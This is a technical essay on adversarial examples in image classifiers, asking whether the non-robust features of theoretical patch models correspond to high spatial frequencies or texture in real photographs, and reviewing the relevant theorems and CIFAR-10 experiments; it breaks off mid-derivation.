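# Do the non-robust features of theoretical data models match high frequencies or texture in real images?

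## Background: small perturbations, spatial frequency and texture

A neural network that classifies a photograph correctly will often misclassify it after its pixels are changed very slightly in a pattern computed to cause the error, even though a person would notice no difference. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. One family of explanations uses synthetic data simple enough for theorists to prove what a network will learn from it. In these data, each input has a few strong features and many weak ones, and a small perturbation can erase the weak ones. A network that relies on the weak features classifies ordinary inputs well and perturbed inputs badly.

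Such a theorem explains how networks behave on photographs only if the weak features have a counterpart in photographs. Theorists usually name one. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, represent an image as a list of patches, a few with a strong feature and most with a weak one. They compare the strong patches to a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, and the weak ones to "the textures of cats and elephants blended into a random background". Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, thought it likely that fine, high-frequency patterns nearly invisible to people are connected with the predictive features that earlier experiments had found in small perturbations.

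A pattern may be erasable by a small perturbation, have a high spatial frequency, or be a texture. These are different properties, and only experiments can show how far they overlap in real images.

### Perturbations, budgets and training

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. An attacker may add a perturbation δ to these numbers if its size is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

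The size of a perturbation can be measured in two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single number. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, or about 3% of the range, and the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers by that much at once. The ℓ2 size is the overall length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing every number by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, also common, allows only a little over two brightness steps per number if the attacker spreads it evenly, but it also allows the attacker to change one number by half the full range and leave the rest unchanged.

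To find a damaging perturbation the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, the network's error score, with respect to the input. This is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each number in the picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps that raise the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any number that has changed by more than the budget back to the edge of the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, starting from a random point.

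Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unmodified images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry's group gave it, looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, the training program runs PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the images that PGD produces, and repeats. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard network that classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 0% under attack at 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% correctly on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Later networks do better, but in March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues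 still judged the best of them far less robust than human vision. Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound, since a stronger attack may succeed where the tested one failed.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The vocabulary of robust and non-robust features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and let a feature be any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that over the whole data distribution it has mean 0 and variance 1. A score for how furry an image looks would qualify. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

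$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is *γ-robustly useful* if it still agrees with the label after the attacker has done their worst to every image, choosing from the set Δ(x) of perturbations that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* satisfies the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. The attacker can make its average agreement with the label negative, so that on average it points to the wrong class. Standard training does not penalize such features, because the loss on clean images depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

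These definitions do not involve frequency or texture, and fur is only an example of a feature. Whether a feature is robust or non-robust depends on how strongly it correlates with the label and how far a perturbation within the budget can push its value the wrong way. A robust feature can therefore become non-robust when the budget grows.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means for the simplest case, a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values. Suppose the attacker has an ℓ2 budget ε, the weights have total length 1, and s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum across the data. Then

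$$\text{robust usefulness} = \rho - \frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

With ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, a feature with s = 5 keeps a correlation of 0.1 under attack, so it is robust. With s = 1, the correlation falls to −0.3. The two features predict the label equally well on clean images, but the second is fragile because the data vary little in its direction, so a small perturbation is large compared with the usual differences between images.

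Goh also found that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust even though all of its predictive content is robust. This can happen when a robust, useful feature is combined with a fragile one that predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point about the definition but answered that their experiments rule this case out, since networks trained on images whose robust features pointed to the wrong class still learned to classify normal photographs.

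Some adversarial perturbations fool one particular network without adding or removing any feature that predicts a label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a given set of weights. If someone measures the frequencies in an adversarial perturbation to draw conclusions about the data, part of what they measure may therefore come from the network alone.

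### Pictures as sums of waves

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of soft light and dark bands that runs across the whole image, with a direction, a spatial frequency (how many light-dark cycles fit across the picture), an amplitude (how strong the bands are) and a phase (where they fall). For a grey image X of N × N pixels, the transform computes

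$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m,n} X[m,n]\; e^{-2\pi i (um+vn)/N}$$

where u and v count cycles across the width and the height. The sum compares the picture with one wave, pixel by pixel, and comes out large when the light and dark areas of the two line up. The result is a complex number whose size gives the amplitude and whose angle gives the phase. No information disappears: adding all the waves back together returns the original pixels. In a 32-pixel image the frequencies along each axis run from 0, which is uniform brightness, to 16 cycles, where neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. For a colour image one transforms each channel separately.

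The squared amplitude of a wave is its power, and the power at every frequency makes up the power spectrum. Plots of the spectrum usually put frequency zero at the centre, so distance from the centre shows frequency and angle shows orientation. By Parseval's theorem, the total power equals the sum of the squared pixel values, up to a constant. An ℓ2 limit therefore allows an attacker the same total power at any frequency, so if attacks concentrate in one part of the spectrum, the cause must be in the data or the network.

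Filters work on this representation. In the version Yin and colleagues use, a low-pass filter keeps the waves in a square around frequency zero, sets the rest to zero and transforms the result back into an image. A high-pass filter does the same with a square around the highest frequency. Their low-pass filter of width 15 blurs a 32 × 32 image, keeping 225 of its 1,024 waves and none with more than seven cycles in either direction. The labels can mislead, because the high-pass filter of width 27 with which they measure "high-frequency energy" keeps 729 of the 1,024 waves and discards only those with two cycles or fewer along at least one axis. They say that they use "high" and "low" as relative terms, with natural images as the reference.

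Natural images have much more power at low frequencies than at high ones. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, photographed six scenes in England and Greece without buildings or roads and found that amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so power falls as 1/f². A wave with 16 cycles then has about 1/256 of the power of a wave with one cycle. The number of waves in each octave, or doubling of frequency, grows as f², which offsets the fall in power, so each octave holds about the same energy. In a 32-pixel image that follows this rule, the octave from 8 to 16 cycles contains about three quarters of the waves up to 16 cycles but only roughly a quarter of the energy.

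The rule holds only on average. Field named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions. *Nature in motion*, an article on how human vision responds to natural scenes, gives a range of 0.8 to 1.6 for the amplitude exponent, with a mean near 1.2. The corresponding range for power is 1.6 to 3.2.

The few strong waves and many weak ones in real images may resemble the synthetic data, but a wave's power doesn't measure how well it predicts the label. When Goh separated CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs into directions of variation, the high-frequency directions were less robust and also less useful for telling the two classes apart. Goh had to add many of these fragile, nearly useless directions together to get a useful non-robust feature.

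### Texture

A texture is a repeated local surface pattern, such as fur, bark or brickwork, that a viewer can recognise without seeing the object's outline. A texture can be coarse, although people often use the word to mean fine detail. For example, broad deckchair stripes that repeat three times across the picture are a low-frequency texture. Even if the stripes have hard edges, the three-cycle sine wave carries about 81% of their energy, and a low-pass filter of width 15 leaves that wave unchanged.

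High frequencies also carry outlines. A sharp boundary between a dark object and a bright sky is not texture, but building such an abrupt step out of smooth waves takes waves of every frequency, including the highest. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, note that edges by themselves have a 1/f² power spectrum. Consistent with this, Koch, Denzler and Redies (2010), in *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art*, found similar spectra in cartoons, comics and mangas. A high-pass filter therefore keeps a good deal of shape, and a network that classifies high-pass images correctly may be using contours.

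The power spectrum is a poor detector of texture because it leaves out phase. In examples from Simoncelli and Olshausen, random noise with the spectrum of a natural scene has no edges or contours, while a photograph's lines and contours remain plain to see after "whitening", which evens out the power across frequencies. Real textures that look different can have similar spectra. *Multiscale relevance of natural images* divides one photograph of the Okavango Delta into fifteen patches, from smooth sky to tangled vegetation, and below the highest frequencies the power in all of them falls with an exponent close to −2. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes two classes of medical image, "fatty" and "dense", that differ visibly in texture but have similar amplitude spectra. They differ mainly in phase, and when experimenters swapped the phases between the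 classes, the after-effects of looking at the images followed the phase.

Robustness is a separate property because it depends on contrast. Suppose each pattern below occurs in only one of two classes and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Pattern | Can the attacker cancel it? | Spatial frequency | Texture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform tint, 4/255 strong | Yes | Zero | No |
| Broad black and white stripes | No | Mostly low | Yes |
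| Crisp black outline | No | All, including the highest | No |
| Faint pixel-sized grain, 4/255 strong | Yes | High | Yes |

Only the grain has all three properties. The weak patches of Li and Li would have to resemble the grain, and it isn't obvious that a cat's coat does. Fur with light and dark hairs fifty brightness steps apart is plainly visible as fur, so it belongs with the stripes, though some fainter regular pattern in the same fur might be small enough to erase.

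## The patch model of robust and non-robust features

How closely a weak patch must resemble faint grain depends on the mathematical assumptions about the patch. Two simpler models came before the patch model. The three differ on whether the fragile part of an input could identify the class by itself, a difference that matters for photographs.

### Two earlier models

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described inputs that are lists of d + 1 numbers. The label y is +1 or −1. The first number equals the label with probability p, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each of the other d numbers is random noise with a very slight lean η towards the label:

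$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak number has the right sign about 52% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak numbers is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong number.

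An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.08, can shift every weak number by 0.08 towards the wrong label. This moves the average to −0.04y, and the averaging classifier is almost always wrong. The strong number, at +1 or −1, barely changes. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with accuracy 1 − δ on clean inputs has accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under attack, which is 19δ when p is 0.95. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can thus be at most 19% accurate under attack. Adversarial training of a linear classifier makes it rely on the strong number and gives 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by a few points.

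They looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust classifier gave none to pixels below a certain correlation.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still presents a version of this example. Researchers disagree about whether photographs force the same trade-off. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that they do not, because close images from different classes are so rare that the benchmarks' test sets contain none. On that view, a classifier could be both accurate and robust, and the trade-off seen in practice comes from how classifiers are trained.

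Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, located the fragility in the network's weights. Their inputs have the form x = Mz + ξ, a combination of basic patterns (the columns of M) plus noise ξ. The list z gives the amount of each pattern, and only about k of its d entries are nonzero. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of those amounts. They proved that standard training of a two-layer network produces many neurons with weights of roughly this form, leaving out constants:

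$$w_i \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \neq j} w^{\star}_{j'} M_{j'}$$

Here w* are the weights in the sum that sets the label. The neuron detects one pattern, M_j, and also responds very slightly to all the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call this second part a dense mixture. A clean input contains few patterns, so it hardly affects the mixture's output. An attacker can add a little of every pattern, and such a perturbation changes the mixture's output roughly √d times as much as a clean input of the same length does. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves most of each neuron unchanged.

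Allen-Zhu and Li saw something similar in a ResNet-34, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Most neurons' weights before and after adversarial training were strongly correlated, although accuracy under attack rose from 0% to more than 42%. They also cautioned that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity, so the mixtures in real networks may have properties other than density.

When the noise is as large as the signal, a dense mixture cannot classify even clean inputs. If real images worked this way, a new network trained only on their non-robust features would perform poorly, whereas in the patch model it would perform very well.

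### The data

Li and Li took the patch format from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020), where most images of a class contain several features that could each identify it, but they changed the features. In their model, an input belongs to one of k classes and has P patches, each a list of d numbers. Each class j has a strong (robust) feature u_j and a weak (non-robust) feature v_j. All 2k features have length 1, and each points along its own coordinate axis, at right angles to the others. One of the d numbers in a patch therefore corresponds to the strong feature of cats, another to the weak feature of cats, another to the strong feature of dogs, and so on. The remaining numbers contain only noise.

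To generate an input, one picks a class y at random, divides the patches into a strong group and a weak group, and fills them in:

$$x_p = \begin{cases} \alpha_p u_y + \xi_p & \text{if } p \text{ is a strong patch} \\ \beta_p v_y + \xi_p & \text{if } p \text{ is a weak patch} \end{cases}$$

The noise ξ_p is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every slot. Two conditions separate the groups. The strong features are much larger than the weak ones, α ≫ β, and the weak ones are so much more numerous that

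$$\sum_{\text{strong}} \alpha_p^{\tau} \ll \sum_{\text{weak}} \beta_p^{\tau}, \qquad \tau \ge 3$$

The ℓ∞ budget ε is slightly larger than β, so an attacker can erase a weak feature but can reduce a strong one only a little.

These two conditions are in tension. Suppose all strong features are the same size, all weak features are the same size, and τ = 3. The weak patches must then outnumber the strong patches by more than (α/β)³ to one. If the strong feature is ten times the size of the weak one, each strong patch requires more than a thousand weak patches, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixel positions.

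Li and Li also set β approximately equal to σ√d, the typical length of the noise in a whole patch, so they describe weak patches as noise-like. But the noise is spread over d slots, while the feature is in only one. With d = 100 and σ = 0.1, the values in their simulation, a weak patch has a 1 in one slot and numbers around ±0.1 in the other 99. Anyone who knew which slot to read could name the class from one patch. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, a classifier has to combine thousands of weak numbers before they become useful.

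### The network and the theorems

The network has two layers. Each class has a set of neurons, each neuron has d weights, and it applies them to every patch in turn. The score for class i adds up the responses of all its neurons to all the patches:

$$F_i(X) = \sum_{r}\sum_{p} \phi\left(\langle w_{i,r},\, x_p\rangle\right)$$

The function φ is a smoothed ReLU. An ordinary ReLU returns zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. The smoothed version rises slowly at first, as a power q of its input (Li and Li use q = 3), and then linearly above a threshold. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

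They first show that the data allow two different solutions. The network classifies clean inputs almost perfectly whether the neurons for each class line up with its weak feature or its strong one, but it fails under attack in the first case and withstands attack in the second. Both solutions have almost no loss on clean data, so the loss alone gives no reason to prefer one. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, no classifier is both accurate on clean inputs and robust to attack.

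The main theorems concern which solution gradient descent reaches from small random weights, when d is large enough. For standard training, Li and Li prove that with high probability:

- The network fits the training set and makes almost no errors on new clean inputs.
- It still classifies almost every input correctly when zeros replace all the strong features.
- It misclassifies almost every input under one particular attack, which replaces the weak features with those of another class. This attack doesn't depend on the network's weights.

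They prove that an adversarially trained network classifies inputs correctly from the strong features alone, and they state that it is robust to every perturbation within the budget on almost every input. The training attack in this theorem is a single gradient step, which is simpler than PGD.

### Eight against fifteen

Most of a neuron's useful weight lies along the two features of its own class, so w ≈ A·u + B·v, where A measures how far the neuron has learned the strong feature u, and B how far it has learned the weak feature v. The simulation that accompanies the theorems is small enough to work through by hand. It has two classes and 16 patches, one strong with α = 2 and fifteen weak with β = 1. The budget is 1.2, and the threshold of the smoothed ReLU is 1. The calculation below omits the noise.

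Early in training the responses are small, so φ(z) = z³/3 and its slope is z². The strong patch gives an input of 2A to the neuron. The gradient along u is the slope, (2A)², times the size of the feature, 2, which makes 8A². Each weak patch contributes B² in the same way, and fifteen of them contribute 15B². With c for the step size and other constants, the updates are

$$A_{t+1} = A_t + 8c\,A_t^2, \qquad B_{t+1} = B_t + 15c\,B_t^2$$

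When growth depends on the square of the current value, a modest advantage becomes a large one. With small steps, 1/A falls by about 8c per step and 1/B by about 15c. If A and B both start at 0.01, their reciprocals start at 100. By the time B, the weak feature, has grown a hundredfold to 1, its reciprocal has fallen by 99. The reciprocal of A, the strong feature, has fallen by only 99 × 8/15, or about 53, so A has roughly doubled to 0.021.

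Once the weak features give the correct class a high score, the loss is close to zero, and the gradient that would have increased A shrinks too. Li and Li prove that A stays close to its initial size throughout the part of training they analyze. The network therefore barely learns the strong feature, even though it is present in every training image.

The initial weights are random, but B would win even if A started nearly twice as large, since 15B only has to exceed 8A. The result is more sensitive to the simulation's other settings. If α were 2.5 instead of 2, the comparison would be 15.6 against 15 and the strong feature would edge ahead. The shape of φ matters too. The comparison would be 16 against 15 with a fourth power in place of the cube, and 2 against 15 with an ordinary ReLU, which has a constant slope. Whether the weak feature wins depends on contrast, number and the network's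 response, so one would have to measure all three to know whether a photograph meets the condition.

### Swapping the weak features

In the theorem on standard training, the attacker changes every weak patch by subtracting β from the slot of the correct class's weak feature and adding ε to the slot of another class's weak feature, v′. The attacker can make both changes at once because an ℓ∞ budget limits each slot separately. The attacker leaves the strong patch unchanged.

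| Slot | Clean input | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak feature of the correct class, in each of 15 patches | 1 | 0 |
| Weak feature of the other class, in each of 15 patches | 0 | 1.2 |
| Strong feature of the correct class, in one patch | 2 | 2 |

With one neuron per class, A = 0.021 and B = 1, each of the fifteen weak patches in the clean input adds φ(1) = 1/3 to the score of the correct class, for a total of 5, and the other class scores zero. After the attack, the weak patches add nothing to the correct class. Each adds φ(1.2), or about 0.53, to the other class, which scores 8. The strong patch is intact and its feature is still the largest in the input, but it adds only about 0.00002 to the correct class because the neuron barely responds to it.

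Any network that has learned the weak features will make the same mistake, because the attacker needed to know only the data. Li and Li suggest this helps explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. It also means the perturbation contains real evidence for the wrong class.

### Adversarial training in two phases

During adversarial training in Li and Li's analysis, the attack takes one gradient step that lowers the score of the correct class, then clips the change at ε. How far the step moves a feature depends on how strongly the network already uses that feature. In the simulation, the step size is 1,000, so if one neuron carries the weak feature, the attack shifts that feature by 1,000 × B³.

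At B = 0.01 this shift is 0.001, which is far too small to matter, so training begins as it would without an attacker, with 15 against 8 in favour of the weak feature. When B reaches 0.1, the shift is 1, which erases the weak feature from the training examples. The feature then stops growing because its slot contains nothing for the network to learn from.

The strong feature can lose at most 1.2 of its 2 units. The remaining 0.8 gives a growth term of 0.8³ A², or about 0.5A², compared with 8A² at full strength. This growth is slow, but by now the weak feature isn't growing at all, so A overtakes B and the network ends up relying on the strong feature. In Li and Li's 1,000-iteration simulation, the change came at around iteration 150. Before it, the network classified clean test inputs perfectly and failed on all the attacked ones. Afterwards, the strong feature and the accuracy under attack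 both began to rise.

The first phase is probably due partly to the choice of attack. PGD moves every number by a full step whatever the size of the slope, so it could erase a weak feature while B is still tiny. Li and Li leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work.

The guarantee against every perturbation is less well supported than the account of which feature grows. In the simulation, clean inputs from the two classes differ by at most about 2 in any slot. The midpoint between two such inputs is therefore at most about 1 from each in any slot, which is within the perturbation budget of 1.2. An attack can move either input to this midpoint, and a classifier can give it only one label. Accuracy against the strongest possible attack therefore cannot be much above 50% in this simulation, even if accuracy against PGD is higher.

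Larger strong features would remove the overlap, but then standard training would no longer favour the weak features. If an input has one strong patch and fifteen weak ones, an attacker can cut the correct strong feature from α to α − ε and add ε of the other class's strong feature to all sixteen patches. A network that relies only on strong features, equally for both classes, then classifies the input correctly only if (α − ε)³ is greater than 16ε³, even in the most favourable case, where responses grow as the cube. This requires α to be more than 3.5 times ε. For standard training to favour the weak feature, α has to be less than 2.5 times β. Since ε is larger than β, no value of α meets both requirements. Adding more weak patches raises both limits, but the minimum α stays above the maximum. Li and Li's proof bounds the other class's score without counting the strong features that an attacker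 could add for that class.

Only the patch model's account of learning can therefore carry over to images. In that account, a classifier can learn many small features instead of a few large ones, but it learns the large ones if an attack erases the small ones during training.

### No frequency and no texture in the mathematics

Li and Li argue that their assumptions fit photographs as processed by a convolutional network with small filters. They write that a few patches contain ears or a nose, while most of the others "look like random noise to human observers", and they place the animals' textures in these noise-like patches. They support the comparison with illustrations of an elephant and a cat. They do not measure the frequency content of weak features or test whether these features are textures, and their proofs use neither property.

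The patch model's non-robust features cannot be identified with high frequencies or texture, because both depend on which pixels are neighbours, and the model does not define neighbours. If the d slots are rearranged in the same way in every patch, the theorems still hold exactly, with the features renumbered. Rearranging the patches leaves every score unchanged, because the network adds up its responses without regard to position. In a photograph, either rearrangement would completely change the power spectrum and break up any texture larger than a patch.

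Treating the slots as pixels would not separate strong features from weak ones by frequency. Each feature would be a single bright pixel in its patch, which has equal power at every frequency, so the two kinds of feature would have spectra of the same shape and differ only in strength. The slots could instead stand for waves, with the weak features assigned to the high frequencies, but that would add an assumption to the model. The argument for that assumption, given later, rests on the power spectrum of natural images.

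### Predictions for photographs

The patch model makes claims about weak features that experiments can test. To find out whether high frequencies or textures correspond to these features, one can replace "weak features" with "high-frequency content" or "texture" in each claim and check whether it still holds.

1. **The weak signal is small.** An attacker with the usual budget must be able to cancel it, so a high-contrast pattern doesn't qualify, however fine it is.

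2. **It is spread over the image.** Weak patches have to outnumber strong ones by a wide margin, and each carries the whole feature. Covering part of a picture should therefore do little harm to a standard network, so long as plenty of weak patches stay visible. If a predictive fine pattern occurs only along the outline of an object, it is in the wrong place for this model.

3. **It predicts the class alone.** With the strong features gone, a standard network should still classify almost perfectly, even if a person looking at the same picture sees only noise. Not every patch model has this property. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), each input has one patch that depends on the label, and the others are pure noise. An image of that kind would have nothing to offer once its strong patch was gone.

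4. **It can be separated from the strong signal.** The two kinds of feature occupy different patches and different slots, so an experimenter could delete either and leave the other untouched. A frequency filter would need to come close to this. Sharp outlines make it difficult, since they have power at high frequencies as well as low ones.

5. **Adversarial training abandons it.** An adversarially trained network should depend on the strong signal, and perturbations made against it should change, because the attack follows whatever features the network uses. If the weak features were high-frequency and the strong ones low-frequency, perturbations would move towards lower frequencies after adversarial training.

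A different set of synthetic data supports the last prediction. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), 70 features were non-robust by construction, and an adversarially trained toy model dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity tested. The standard model dropped none at two of these levels. In the patch model, "abandoned" is less strict, because the theory keeps B small but not zero. Since the highest score decides the answer, even a small remaining response could sometimes pick the right class when an image contains nothing else. An adversarially trained network could therefore do slightly better than chance on the weak signal alone without refuting the model, but doing nearly as well as a standard network would refute it.

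## How the patch model was tested on real images

In the patch model, setting the strong slots to zero leaves an input with only weak features. Photographs have no such slots, so researchers have used trained networks to separate the features. Ilyas and colleagues developed two ways to do this, and Li and Li later used one of them to compare their theory with real images.

### Rebuilding images from a network's representation

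The early layers of a classifier turn an image x into a list of numbers g(x), its representation, and the last layer computes the class scores as weighted sums of those numbers. Ilyas and colleagues treated the numbers as the features that the network uses. To make a new training image, they took a photograph x with label y and a second photograph picked at random. They then adjusted the pixels of the second photograph until its representation was close to that of the first:

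$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{z} \|g(z) - g(x)\|_2$$

On CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The finished image x̂ got the label y. It may still contain much of the second photograph, but that content can't help a network predict y, because the second photograph was chosen at random.

When g came from an adversarially trained network, the result was a "robust" training set, in which people can recognise the labelled class. When g came from a standard network, the result was a "non-robust" set. Its images mostly still look like the second photograph, so their labels seem wrong. Ilyas and colleagues then gave new networks standard training on each set and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, with ℓ2 budgets for the attacks:

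| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

The network trained on the non-robust set does well on clean images but fails completely under attack, much like a patch-model network that has learned only weak features. However, when the search for each training image began from random noise instead of a photograph, clean accuracy fell to 45.60% for the non-robust set but stayed at 84.10% for the robust one. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the non-robust images made from noise were too unlike ordinary photographs.

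The robust set gives a network some robustness without adversarial training, but much less than adversarial training does. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the network trained on the robust set classified 2.0% of the attacked images correctly, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks on this network changed predictive features, so it had found non-robust features in the supposedly robust images. When the experimenters built another "robust" set from this network's representation, the images looked like the non-robust set.

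This counts against the patch model's prediction that an experimenter could delete the weak features and leave the strong ones untouched. In photographs, the two seem to be mixed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* concludes that the features depend both on the data and on how a network processes its input.

### Relabelling adversarial examples

Representation matching doesn't limit the total change to an image, so the added pattern may not be small, but the other method ensures that it is. Ilyas and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 photograph, chose a wrong class t, and used 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 that made a standard network classify the image as t. They then labelled the perturbed image t. To a person, the resulting training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels.

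In one version they chose t at random for each image. In the other, t was always the next class in the list, so that every picture of one class got the same wrong label. New networks trained on these sets classified unmodified test photographs with the following accuracy:

| Test photographs | Trained on originals | Random relabelling | Next-class relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
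| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad animal classes, ε = 3) | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |

This is the best evidence that photographs contain something like the patch model's weak features. The test images were unaltered, so if a network classified them using a pattern it had learned from the perturbations, the images must already have contained that pattern.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out a gap in the argument for random relabelling. A perturbation aimed at "cat" can also slightly increase a robust cat feature. Random relabelling removes the feature's original correlation with the labels, so even a slight increase leaves it correlated with the new label, and a network can learn from it. Goh took ten linear features that had passed a robustness test and trained a linear classifier only on those. With random relabelling, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, where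 chance is 10%. Because this test used only linear features, the true leakage could be larger.

With next-class relabelling, the same classifier scored 6.81%, so Goh found no leakage there. In that set, the robust features consistently predict the wrong label, and a small perturbation can't reverse them. The 43.7% result is therefore safer, although it is lower.

Next-class relabelling also makes the two kinds of feature predict different classes at test time. A picture of a cat labelled "deer" has the strong features of a cat and, from the perturbation, the weak features of a deer. Both predict the training label perfectly. On ordinary test photographs, a network that had learned the weak features would give the true class, and one that had learned the strong features would give the next class in the list. Ilyas and colleagues' network gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class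 16.2%.

The patch model predicts the right direction but a far more lopsided result than the real network produced. In Li and Li's simulation, the attack would put 1.2 units of the new class's weak feature into each of fifteen patches. The weak feature's early growth rate would be 15 × 1.2³, or about 26, compared with 8 for the strong feature, so the network would learn almost nothing about the strong feature and would give the true class nearly every time. The real network also learned something from the visible animals and vehicles, and about 40% of its answers fitted neither explanation.

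Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed "adversarial bugs", which fool only one network, and found that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated this on CIFAR-10. Training on such examples gave 11.3% accuracy with random relabelling and 7.8% with next-class relabelling, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary PGD examples, so ordinary PGD does pick up patterns from the data.

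The other objection is that the new network only copies the old one through its labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that copying features is what they had in mind, and that it only works if the first network's features are good. Their example is a mediocre classifier that labels green pictures as frogs. A new network trained on those labels will learn to associate green with frogs, which will help it recognize real frogs. A green background is about as low in frequency as a cue can be. Relabelling passes on whatever features the first network used, coarse or fine, so the method's success is not evidence about their frequency.

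### Li and Li's experiment

Li and Li wanted to know which kind of feature a network learns, and when. In their theory, they measure this with *feature learning accuracy*, which is how often the network still gives the right class after they replace one kind of feature with zeros. For photographs, they used representation matching instead. They rebuilt each dataset once from the representation of a standard network and once from that of an adversarially trained network, then tested networks on both rebuilt sets during training.

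Li and Li trained on normal images, with or without an attacker, and tested on rebuilt ones. Ilyas and colleagues had done the reverse in the original experiment, training on rebuilt images and testing on normal ones.

| Dataset | Network | ℓ∞ budget | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ResNet18 | 0.3 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | 200 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | 200 |

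Li and Li present the results as curves and give no final accuracies in the text. They report that on all three datasets, networks in standard training learned mainly the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed those features and strengthened the robust ones. Both findings agree with the theorems. Their description of the curves doesn't mention the two phases seen in the simulation.

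Because the attack budgets differ, "non-robust" covers quite different things across the three datasets. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, nearly ten times as much as on CIFAR-10, so the attacker could erase a pattern that is plainly visible on a digit.

### Features defined by the networks that use them

Part of this agreement follows from the way Li and Li built the test images. Write the last layer of the standard network as a matrix W and a list of constants b. If the search succeeds, the rebuilt image has almost the same representation as the original, and therefore almost the same scores:

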